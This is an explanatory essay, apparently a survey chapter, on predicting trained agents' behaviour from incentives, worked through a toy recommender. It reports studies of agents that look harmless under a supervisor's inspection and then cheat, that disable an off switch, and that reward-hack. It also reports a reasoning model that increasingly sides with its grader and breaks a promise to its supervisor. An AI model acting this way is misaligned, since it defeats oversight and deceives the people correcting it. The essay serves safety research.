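The repair needs a reward computed as if the post had not changed the user's opinion. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a general recipe. They call a variable delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, as political beliefs are. For the recommender, the recipe runs like this:

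1. Choose the delicate variable, here the opinion O.
2. Choose a baseline decision, here the neutral post.
3. Work out the opinion that each user would have under the baseline. Here nobody is polarised.
4. Score each post by the clicks it would get from users who see that post but hold the baseline opinions.
5. Train the policy on that score.

With O held at 0, the click formula gives 0.50 for the neutral post and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40 for the polarising one. A policy that shows the polarising post with probability p scores 0.50 − 0.10p, so the optimum moves from p = 1 to p = 0. The company loses 0.05 in real clicks. In the modified model, no path runs from the post to opinion, so there is no instrumental control incentive on opinion under any policy.

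The baseline must not depend on the decision, or the decision will again affect the objective through it. The 2022 paper offers three ways to set the baseline: simulate a policy that the designers trust, write a rule for how the variable would evolve by itself, or freeze the variable at its starting value. By this account, the 2021 user model was a path-specific objective with frozen preferences.

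A poor baseline can defeat the purpose. Suppose polarised users click more, but only on polarising posts, so that U = 0.5 + D·(0.3·O − 0.1). Suppose also that the designers' baseline is their existing recommender, which shows everyone the polarising post.

| Baseline | Users polarised under the baseline | Score, neutral post | Score, polarising post | Optimal post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | None | 0.50 | 0.40 | Neutral |
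| Existing recommender | Half | 0.50 | 0.55 | Polarising |

Neither row has an instrumental control incentive on opinion, but the optimal policy in the second row polarises half the users.

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the idea on an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can barge them into the river. An ordinary optimal agent barges and earns 10. An agent trained with the person's position fixed at "on the path" takes the long way. The researchers then made this second agent act at random 10% of the time. It sometimes barged by accident and then deliberately took the short way, because its objective excludes its effect on the person's position but it can still respond to where the person is.

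On a score that also deducts 11 for barging, the ordinary agent gets −1, the path-specific agent 1 and the error-prone agent 0.9. The gap between the last two is small only because of the size of the deduction. The error-prone agent scores 1.43 without the deduction, so it must barge in about one run in twenty, and a deduction of 50 would lower its score to about −1.

Their second test used an existing simulation of content recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grow more interested in the topics they see, and users who click visit more often. A population of small neural networks learns to predict which articles users want, and every ten steps copies of the best networks replace the worst. This favours networks that make users more predictable. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, and changed the score used to choose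 which networks to copy. They ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds.

All three baselines slowed the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, and simulating a uniformly random policy did marginally better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Preferences still drifted because users in this simulation always come to like what they see. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender speeds it up by showing users the same topics repeatedly. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable stable if it is robust to such unintended influence, which preferences in this simulation are not. They think political preferences may plausibly be stable, since these already withstand competing pressures, but say that this seems hard to prove.

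### Clicks that nobody has observed

Armstrong and Gorman criticize the fourth step, which requires the designer to know what users would do in a situation that may never occur. In their example, a mobile game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who has an expensive weapon, so that the player loses and wants to buy the weapon. A designer could try to remove the incentive for such matches by predicting purchases as if the player's ranking of weapons had not changed.

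This works if the cheap and expensive weapons are both swords, because the player learns the same skills either way and only the ranking differs. But if the expensive weapon is a mace, the match changes both the ranking and the player's knowledge of how to fight with a mace. No player in the data has the new knowledge but the old ranking, so a learner can attribute the purchases to the knowledge, hold the ranking fixed as instructed, and keep promoting the mace.

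The recommender has the same problem if every user is susceptible. The log then contains only unpolarised users who saw the neutral post and clicked at a rate of 0.50, and polarised users who saw the polarising post and clicked at 0.70. The formulas 0.5 + 0.3·O − 0.1·D and 0.5 + 0.2·D both fit these records exactly. But with opinion held at 0, the first predicts a click rate of 0.40 for the polarising post and the second predicts 0.70. More data of the same kind can't show which formula is right.

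If 95% of users are susceptible, there is some evidence, but not much. Showing the polarising post to 200 users leaves about ten unpolarised, and chance typically shifts their measured click rate by 0.15, more than the 0.10 that separates the two posts. Showing it to about 2,000 users would reduce this error to 0.05. Armstrong and Gorman also warn that such rare users may be unusual, like an artist who buys the mace for its looks, and that their behaviour would then determine how the system treats everyone.

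In replies to the post, the researchers behind the original proposal agreed that a variable without a control incentive may still be influenced, especially if it is statistically dependent on the utility. They had added the word "instrumental" to the concept's name to separate goals from side effects. Armstrong answered that the danger went beyond side effects, because the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. They accepted that there might be "interesting subtleties". Carey and colleagues had already cautioned in 2020 that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if variables act as proxies for one another.

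The new name addresses the worry about side effects but not the one about missing evidence. Holtman suggested adding gameplay knowledge to the diagram and holding that fixed too, which would work in the mace example but would make the system worse at selling anything. On the wider problem, Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments generally can't identify path-specific effects over more than one time step, though a simulator can compute them. Carey cites later work in which Carroll and colleagues infer hidden preferences from gradual shifts in behaviour over long interactions, given some further assumptions. He thinks the need for such knowledge is one reason few people have used these objectives in practice.

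### What a perfect learner would still get wrong

Better training fixes only some of these failures. Accidental barging disappears when the agent stops making mistakes. With 200 clean records for each post and opinion held at neutral, a learner still picks the polarising post in about 2% of runs, but more data removes that error.

With the fitted user model, better training makes the recommender more likely to cause harm. If the company fits the model to only 200 users per post, the recommender is harmless by luck in about one run in six. With unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, it polarises half its users in every run. The poor baseline also causes harm at the optimum, so in neither case does low regret show that the recommender is harmless.

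Perfect optimisation would not fix the mace problem either, because the optimiser would be maximising a wrongly estimated score. Only evidence about the missing cases, or a correct assumption about them, would fix it.

Side effects remain even if the score is exactly right. In the version of the recommender where the polarising post is simply more clickable, holding opinion fixed changes nothing. An impact measure would help here by penalising changes from a baseline. With a penalty of λ for each polarised user, the polarising post scores 0.55 − 0.5λ and the neutral post scores 0.50, so the neutral post scores higher once λ is above 0.1. But the penalty makes opinion part of the objective, which creates an instrumental control incentive on opinion. Ward and colleagues point out that such a system may try to stop users from developing new interests. A path-specific objective avoids this problem,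 but they concede that it does nothing about echo chambers.

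## Accounting for the learning algorithm

Two teams could train recommenders on the same users, posts and clicks and get different policies because they used different learning algorithms. The same causal influence diagram would describe both projects. If the training process is the agent, as Kenton and colleagues argue, then the algorithm is part of the agent, and an analyst has to know how the algorithm learns before applying a conclusion about incentives to the policy it produced.

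### When something overrides the policy's choice

Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes that the system carries out the actions its policy chooses. In practice, a supervisor may interrupt the system, a filter may block an action, or a robot's motor may fail. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt, models such cases with a modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The modified version adds a function that gives the probability of each action being carried out, given the state and the entire policy. Because it depends on the entire policy, this function can represent a supervisor who checks how the system would behave in other states before letting it continue.

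Suppose a moderation filter removes one in five of the recommender's polarising posts and leaves an empty slot, which gets no clicks. A policy that always chooses the polarising post then averages 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 clicks, less than the 0.50 from the neutral post. A learner that tries out whole policies and keeps the one with more clicks settles on the neutral post. Another learner keeps a running average of clicks for each post, counting only the times users saw it. Its averages are 0.55 and 0.50, so it settles on the polarising post, with a regret of 0.06. It would do the same if the filter removed nine in ten.

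The second learner would switch if its log recorded the post that the policy chose instead of what appeared on the screen, because the empty slots would then lower the polarising post's average to 0.44. Whether the system adapts to the filter therefore depends on what the log records, which a diagram of posts, opinions and clicks would not show.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a policy can avoid interference. It can steer towards situations with less interference, for example by disabling an off switch in advance. They call the incentive to do this an adversarial state incentive. It can also avoid triggering the interference, for example by looking harmless to an overseer who inspects it. They call the incentive to do this an adversarial policy incentive. Which of these incentives an algorithm has depends on the equation it solves.

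Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s by solving

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The override function doesn't appear in this equation, so the solution is the policy that would be optimal if nobody ever interfered. A related algorithm, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of the next action under the current policy. "The next action" can mean the one the policy would choose (Virtual Sarsa) or the one that actually happens (Empirical Sarsa). Algorithms such as evolution strategies skip these estimates and simply compare the total rewards of whole policies.

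| Algorithm | Solution | Adversarial state incentive | Adversarial policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | The policy that is optimal without interference | Not admitted | Not admitted |
| Empirical Sarsa | A policy that allows for interference at later steps but not at the present one; sometimes no solution exists | Admitted | Not admitted |
| Evolution strategies | The policy that is optimal given the interference | Admitted | Admitted |

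The proofs that Q-learning and Sarsa reach these solutions require the learner to experience every action in every state infinitely often, and interference can prevent that. For example, a filter that removed every polarising post would leave the recommender with no data about such posts.

Langlois and Everitt also tested the algorithms on a task where the agent can earn more by misleading its supervisor. The agent chooses whether to do a job in a simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it ends up in the other setting. Doing the job honestly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality, and aborting earns -3. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation and forces the agent to abort if the policy exploits the flaw there. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of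 its training runs, and the average rewards can be calculated from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Setting chosen | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the job | Exploits | 2.7 |

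An agent that chose reality and did the job honestly in both settings would average 1.8. Evolution strategies found the optimal policy, which behaves well under inspection and cheats afterwards. An analyst who assumed optimality would have predicted this behavior for every algorithm and been wrong about the other three. Q-learning's regret is 5.3. Langlois and Everitt still consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four here, because their agents cheat openly, which reveals the flaw in the reward.

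In a second task, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left it alone, although some Virtual Sarsa runs wavered late in training. In a third task, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky on its route for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. Ideally, an agent would ignore interference from a supervisor but not interference it brings on itself. Q-learning can get both cases right if engineers log the executed action when the interference comes from a supervisor and the chosen action when the agent causes it.

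Knowing whether a learning algorithm is on-policy or off-policy isn't enough to predict how a system will treat its supervisor. Earlier researchers had suspected that on-policy algorithms, which evaluate the policy they are following, respond to interference, while off-policy algorithms, which evaluate a different policy, ignore it. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interference.

### Two diagrams of one Q-learner

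Carey describes a related problem, which he credits to Paul Christiano. In the example, a Q-learner's action affects the next state, which in turn affects the reward. The natural diagram uses the real reward as the decision's utility. It has a path from the decision through the next state to the reward, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state. But an analyst could instead define the agent as only the part of the same program that looks up the Q-values and picks the highest. The agent's utility is then the Q-value, which depends only on the current state and the action. No path runs through the next state, so the diagram no longer admits the incentive.

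In the recommender, the Q-values are the learned averages, 0.50 and 0.55. The first diagram gives the usual instrumental control incentive on opinion. In the second, changing users' opinions doesn't change the stored 0.55, so the diagram hides the influence, just as the user model fitted to past clicks does. As Carey puts it, the influence may still be "finely-tuned to the agent's objective". Adding the Q-values as a second decision, with their accuracy as its utility, doesn't help, because the same variables satisfy the criterion for a control incentive.

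If the averages keep updating from real clicks, the first diagram predicts better, because the policy will eventually follow any change in how users react. If the engineers have frozen the averages, the second diagram describes the program correctly, but its "no incentive" result doesn't mean the program is harmless to users.

### Incentives that an algorithm hides

An algorithm may also fail to act on an incentive because it never connects an action with its later benefit. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that change the data they will later face, as a recommender does when it changes its users. They call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* from a learner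 that would not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. We can tell whether an incentive is present from a model with numbers, but whether it is revealed depends on the algorithm, and whether the learner pursues it can differ from run to run.

Suppose each user visits the recommender twice, and being polarised on the first visit makes a user click more on the second. On either visit, an unpolarised user gives the neutral post 0.50 clicks on average and the polarising post 0.40. A learner that counts only the clicks from the current visit always shows the neutral post and gets 1.00 clicks per user over the two visits. Showing the polarising post first and the neutral post second would get 1.05, because a polarised user gives the neutral post 0.65 clicks. The incentive to polarise users therefore exists, but it is hidden because this learner does not act on it.

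Now suppose the company trains 20 of these recommenders side by side, each with its own users, and regularly replaces those with the fewest total clicks by copies of those with the most. Any recommender that happens to show polarising posts on first visits has an advantage, and copying spreads this behaviour. The replacement process reveals the incentive even though the engineers haven't changed the reward or how each recommender learns.

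This kind of replacement is the core of population-based training, a form of meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts the learners themselves, including settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues tested its effect with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The reward is

R = (1 if it cooperated last round) − (½ if it cooperates now) − ½.

An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects earns −½, but defecting earns ½ more in the current round, whatever the agent's last move was. The researchers told the agents to count only the current reward, so an agent passes the test if it defects.

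Ordinary learners almost always passed the first test. Learners trained with population-based training often failed it, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements. Replacing this outer process with a more conventional learning algorithm that maximised reward over several rounds also produced cooperation, so the effect isn't specific to copying. The pattern was the same in a second test, in which the system made predictions and could make later ones easier by getting a current one wrong.

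Q-learning could fail without any meta-learning. An agent that has been cooperating mostly records cooperation following cooperation, for a reward of 0, while one that has been defecting mostly records defection following defection, for a reward of −½. Cooperation can therefore look as good as defection in the agent's averages, even though defecting always gives a higher immediate reward. With a starting memory chosen to produce this effect, 10 of 30 runs settled into cooperating most of the time and the other 20 learned to defect, so an analyst who looked at only one run could have reached either conclusion. Without that starting memory, the agents always defected.

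Context swapping, the proposed remedy, rotates the learners through copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits another. In the two-visit example, a recommender that showed a user the polarising post would get its 0.40, but the extra clicks would go to whichever recommender served that user next. In the game, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although cooperation still appeared up to 20% of the time with ten learners and replacement after every round.

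In their simulated recommender, which Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training over 20 trials. It also changed the mix of users faster and moved users' interests faster and further. The remedy, swapping, did little to slow this. The researchers think swapping suits the simulation badly because the copies of the environment drift apart, so what works in one may not work in another. The extra influence appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, so a test on a weak early version could have missed the problem.

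The same difficulty applies to deliberately short-sighted training methods such as MONA. If developers trained several MONA agents and kept the one with the highest total reward over whole tasks, this would restore some of the pressure towards multi-step reward hacking that MONA removes. A company also runs this kind of outer process when it compares versions of a recommender over a month, keeping each user on one version.

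### Goals other than the reward

A policy can earn high reward during training while pursuing something else that coincided with reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this is the normal outcome. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In the essay's main example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the rubbish going in, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the AI later works out that the button produces the reward, it still has no reason to seize the button, because the computations that training strengthened were about rubbish.

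On a diagram with reward as the utility, the optimal policy would seize the button if it could. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the optimal policy support this prediction only for a learner that tries everything. Turner compares such a learner to a person whose learning algorithm forces them to travel across the world to try cocaine, and points out that a real system that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

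Turner responds to the objection that training selects for agents that get high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If reward comes only from reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for getting reward. Turner also notes that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced humans, who mostly don't try to maximise it. Turner later limited the argument to a family of algorithms that adjust the policy directly without a model of the environment, and said that starting from a pretrained language model might affect the argument in ways not analysed in the essay.

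Experiments had already produced agents with the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, where the only reward came from reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. Its training reward had been high, so measuring regret during training would not have revealed the problem. Ward and colleagues contrast such misgeneralisation, where a system extrapolates in an unintended way from feedback that may be correct, with reward hacking, where the objective itself is at fault.

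Other tests gave similar results. An agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze went to a yellow gem instead of a red line 89% of the time. In a game that rewarded opening chests, an agent trained where keys were scarce kept collecting every key when keys were plentiful. The CoinRun agent's actor and critic learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor moved right, and the critic assigned high value to a particular location.

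Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to collect coins wherever they were.

The recommender could fail in the same way. Suppose every polarising post in training was long and every neutral post was short. A policy that picks long posts and one that picks whatever gets the most clicks would both always show the polarising post and have zero regret. If the company then introduced long neutral posts and short polarising ones, the first policy would stop polarising people and have a regret of 0.05, while the second would polarise half its users as before.

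### Evidence from frontier models

More recent evidence complicates Turner's conclusion. Researchers reported in 2025 that frontier reasoning models trained on coding tasks sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they intended to cheat. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, will reward. They studied four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each stage on fabricated documents in which the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers.

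Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader. Its behaviour changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The increase was smaller and less certain in some other coding tests.

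Training that specifically rewards cheating had a similar effect. It raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, both open-weight models. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents its grader internally and that suppressing this representation during training lowered the model's reward, which suggests that the representation had been helping it score.

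These results count against the expectation that trained policies will mostly ignore the process that rewards them, at least for pretrained models after a great deal of reinforcement learning. For such a model, an incentive analysis with the grader's score as the utility may predict behaviour better late in training than early, provided the analyst also knows what the model believes about the grader. The results don't show that the models are reward optimisers in Turner's sense, because the researchers define reward-seeking more broadly and would count a model that satisfies the grader in order to protect some other goal.

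### Incentives as selection pressure

Defenders of incentive analysis can accept most of this and reply that an incentive describes the pressure that training puts on a policy. Everitt and colleagues hold a similar view, calling incentives one force among several. Turner also finds it useful to ask which behaviours training selects for, mainly to identify possible failures to examine.

The strength of the pressure depends on the algorithm and where it starts. Many algorithms adjust the log-odds of an action, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the action's probability, in whichever direction raises expected reward. For the recommender, the incentive is a gain of 0.05 whatever the value of p, but the average adjustment is proportional to 0.05 × p × (1 − p). This is 0.0125 at p = 0.5 and about 0.0005, or 25 times less, at p = 0.01. A learner that follows these average adjustments takes about nine times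 as long to reach p = 0.9 from 0.01 as from 0.5. At p = 0 there is no pressure.

On this reply, therefore, an incentive doesn't imply that the trained policy will show the behaviour, since the pressure may be too weak or the run too short. Nor does it establish what the policy aims at. Pressure acts on behaviour during training, so it can't separate an agent that wants the coin from one that wants the right-hand wall if the coin is always at that wall. The pressure also comes from whatever the whole procedure selects for, including any outer process, and this may differ from the utility in the analyst's diagram. An incentive is still a reason to look for the behaviour. Verdicts from missing paths that hold for every policy also stand, provided the diagram includes everything that shapes the policy.

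### What to record about a training run

An analyst who wants to apply an incentive verdict to a trained policy should first write down the following:

1. The rule that the algorithm uses to update the policy, including how it discounts later rewards. The name alone may not be enough, since the two versions of Sarsa treat a supervisor's override differently.
2. Whether the log contains the action the policy chose or the action that took place, and how often the two differed. If they differed, the diagram should show the problem that the algorithm solves, which may leave the override out.
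3. Every process that selected among learners, settings or saved versions, including tests on live users, together with its measure of success and the period it covered. A process that counts later rewards needs its own diagram, with those rewards as utilities.
4. Whether each learner met the same users again after influencing them.
5. The starting policy, and how many times training tried the behaviour in question. A recommender that starts at p = 0.01 and serves 400 users will show the polarising post about four times, too few to learn anything from.
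6. Features that always accompanied high reward, such as the length of a post, and the share of training cases in which they came apart from it. If that share is zero, the verdict covers only conditions like those in training.
7. How much reinforcement learning the model had undergone, and what it could have learned about its grader from its training data or its tasks.
8. The number of independent runs and how many of them ended with the behaviour. If there was only one, the analyst can't tell a reliable effect of the algorithm from chance.

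## Replacing optimality with a limit on regret

Even with a complete record of a training run, we don't know how far the trained policy falls short of the optimum. Some recent theorems require only an upper limit on this shortfall, called regret, but the limit must hold in many situations rather than just one.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, showed that an agent whose regret stays low under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The agent has learned the model in the sense that anyone who knows the utility function and can see which policy the agent adopts after each change can work out the model from those policies.

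### How a change of decision reveals a probability

The agent in this theorem makes one decision. The observer knows which variables exist and how they determine utility, but not how they affect one another or how probable their values are. The environment changes in a way the agent knows about, and the agent picks a policy for the changed environment without retraining. These changes are mechanism interventions, since the agent can adapt to them. They can fix a variable's value, transform it by a rule (such as swapping yes and no), or do either some of the time.

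Richens and Everitt add two conditions. The decision must not affect utility through any other variable, and no single decision can be best in every environment. If one were, an agent could choose it without knowing anything about the environment.

The recommender meets both conditions if the diagram leaves out opinion and makes clicks depend directly on the post and on whether the user is susceptible. The click rates stay the same (0.50 for the neutral post, and 0.70 or 0.40 for the polarising one). Suppose an observer knows these rates but not how many users are susceptible. The company keeps a share q of its users and replaces the others with people who are never susceptible, and the recommender knows q. If half of the original users are susceptible, the polarising post earns

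0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 × q = 0.4 + 0.15q.

This is more than 0.50 when q is above two thirds, so an optimal recommender shows the neutral post below that point and the polarising post above it. Without seeing any clicks, an observer who sees the switch at q = 2/3 can solve 0.3 × s × 2/3 = 0.1 to find that the susceptible share s is 0.5.

A recommender with some regret may switch at the wrong point, but only where the two posts differ by no more than the regret limit.

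| Regret limit in every mixture | Where the recommender may switch (q) | Susceptible share the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 to 0.73 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| 0.02 | 0.53 to 0.80 | 0.42 to 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 to 1, or never | 0.33 to 1 |

With a regret limit of 0.05, a recommender can show the neutral post in every mixture, so its choices need not depend on its users.

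The same method can find arrows in the causal graph. Suppose the observer wants to know whether sorting feeds by topic makes users more susceptible than sorting them by date. With every feed sorted by topic, the recommender switches at q = 0.42, which implies that 80% of users are susceptible. With every feed sorted by date, it switches at 0.83, which implies 40%. If regret is at most 0.01, the true share is between 72% and 88% for topic and between 36% and 44% for date. These ranges don't overlap, so the sorting must affect susceptibility, and the observer draws an arrow from sorting to susceptibility. If the switches had implied 50% and 45%, the ranges would have overlapped and the observer would have left the arrow out.

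The general proof repeats these steps for each variable, starting with those that affect utility directly and working backwards. If the policies are optimal, it recovers the exact graph and probabilities for everything upstream of the utility in almost all models. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as a model where a variable changes how widely utility varies but not its average. If the policies instead have limited regret, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the limit as long as the limit is small, and the recovered graph may lack weak arrows but contains no false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an agent with a slightly wrong causal model can compute policies whose regret is proportional to the model's errors, for any utility defined on the same variables.

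They tested the method on 1,000 random simulated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. The simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the regret limit. With a limit of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the decisions, the method identified which variable was the cause in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. For the recommender, 30% of the difference is 0.015. The test is fairly easy, because random errors tend to cancel out, while a trained system's errors may all be biased in the same direction.

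An analyst usually has to draw a causal diagram from outside knowledge, so recovering one from the agent's behaviour would be valuable. But the theorem requires that the decision affect utility directly, not through other variables, which also rules out every instrumental control incentive. The recommender fitted the theorem only because we left opinion out, so the recovered model can't show whether the recommender gains by influencing opinion. The theorem currently helps with questions about what a system responds to, but not what it tries to influence. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to decisions that act through the environment.

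### Agents that accept many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop that condition. They study agents that act repeatedly in a fixed environment while their goals vary. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can observe the current state and get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is its number of steps.

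An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to some depth, it succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the highest attainable probability. Unlike regret, which is a difference in performance, this limit sets the required success probability in proportion to the highest attainable one. With δ = 0.5, if an optimal agent reaches a goal once in a thousand attempts, the agent need only reach it once in two thousand.

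The observer extracts a probability by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a recommender of this kind can show the polarising post to unpolarised users ten times, and that polarised users eventually return to their old opinions. It can begin with action A and win if at most k of the ten attempts polarise the user, or begin with action B and win if more than k do. Nothing it does in between changes the odds, so its first action shows which bet it treats as more likely to win. The observer raises k and notes the value at which the agent switches from B to A.

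If the post polarises a user half the time, then in 10 attempts "at most four" has probability 0.38 and "at most five" has probability 0.62. An optimal agent therefore switches at k = 5, which gives an estimate of (5 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.45. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may switch at 4, 5 or 6, which gives estimates from 0.35 to 0.55. With 100 attempts it must switch between 48 and 52, so the estimate is within 0.025 of the truth even if the agent succeeds only half as often as an optimal one.

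The general bound on the error, for a true probability p and goals up to depth n, is

|estimate − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A bet on m attempts has depth 2m + 1. In the example, the formula allows an error of 0.22 for ten attempts and 0.07 for 100, so it is looser than the exact calculation. The formula is weakest for rare events, such as a stop request that arrives in one episode in a hundred. With 100 attempts and δ = 0.5, an event with probability 0.01 has an error bound of 0.014, so the agent may treat it as never happening.

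The experiment used a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The researchers trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour and queried them with goals of various depths. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, which limits worst-case regret. The average error in the extracted probabilities still fell from 0.171 for the least trained agents and shallowest goals to 0.031 for the most trained agents and deep goals, so low average regret was enough for the procedure to work in practice. However, each agent had explicitly learned a model of the environment and planned with it. Although the procedure used only the agents' choices, the experiment doesn't show that it would work on a network that wasn't built around a model.

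The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which action is best now, but not by how much. If every action led to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, any choice would be optimal whatever those probabilities were, so the choices couldn't reveal them. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract any information about the probabilities from the policy of an optimal agent of this kind. Analysts therefore can't count on finding a world model in a system trained only for its next reward, and the same seems true of MONA, which is short-sighted by design. The 2024 theorem does cover single decisions, because the environment changes in that setting, and the points at which the policy changes in response provide information about the probabilities.

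Agents that adapt to new goals also need less causal knowledge than agents that adapt to new environments. To plan, an agent has to predict the next state, but it doesn't need to know which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. If users' opinions and their clicks change in the same step, the extracted model may not show which one affects the other, and an incentive analysis depends on the direction of that effect.

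Richens and colleagues add that the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. To recover the agent's own model of the world, an analyst can instead assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to that model. The same procedure then recovers it, including its mistakes. This may be more useful for predicting behaviour, since a recommender whose model wrongly implies that polarising users helps it meet its objective will act on that mistake.

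### What behaviour in one environment implies about another

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study what someone who has observed a system in one environment can predict about its behaviour in a new one. They assume that the system maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the original environment. They call such a system grounded. Its internal model may be wrong about other environments, so its decisions there can be far from optimal.

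In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and a new drug is about to fix every patient's blood pressure at a level that 40% of them already had. Among those 40%, treatment A works for everyone and treatment B for half, which gives A a lead of 0.2 in the overall success rate. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond to either treatment at the new blood pressure, so the system's internal model could imply that A works and B fails for all of them, or the reverse, without contradicting any observation. A's overall success rate minus B's is therefore between 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, and the observer can't rule out either choice.

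Suppose similarly that the company closes its website, and every user has to use the phone app. If 80% of users already used the app, and the polarising post earned 0.55 from them against 0.50 for the neutral one, they contribute 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 to the difference between the posts. The other 20% could add or subtract up to 0.20. An observer can be sure that a grounded recommender will keep preferring the polarising post only if more than about 95% of users were already on the app.

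Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable if the observer can exclude at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can exclude all but one. The exact condition for predictability depends mostly on how common the new circumstances already were. If the system knows that something about a variable will change, but not what, the observer can't use its past behaviour to exclude any decision. Data about the new population helps, though not always enough. For an older group of patients, 90% of whom have the blood pressure in question, the observer still can't exclude either treatment. Watching the system in several environments narrows the range of possible decisions, and so does knowing part of the causal structure, if the system's model is consistent with that structure.

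Loosening the assumptions widens the ranges. A weaker assumption is that the system reliably drops a decision only when another is better by some margin λ. With a margin of 0.02, the share of users already on the app has to exceed 97%. In the medical example, the lowest possible difference between A and B falls from −0.4 to −0.55 if the system's probabilities are off by up to 0.1. It falls to −0.64 if the system pursues its own measure of health, which agrees with the real measure at least 90% of the time when the real measure indicates health. If nothing connects the two measures, it falls to −1, which rules nothing out. The last two cases apply to a policy that learned the wrong goal in training.

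Bellot and colleagues show that a system's decisions can never reveal whether, according to its internal model, a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Any behaviour is compatible with a model in which there is no difference, and the range of differences compatible with the behaviour always has a width of 1 on a utility scale from 0 to 1.

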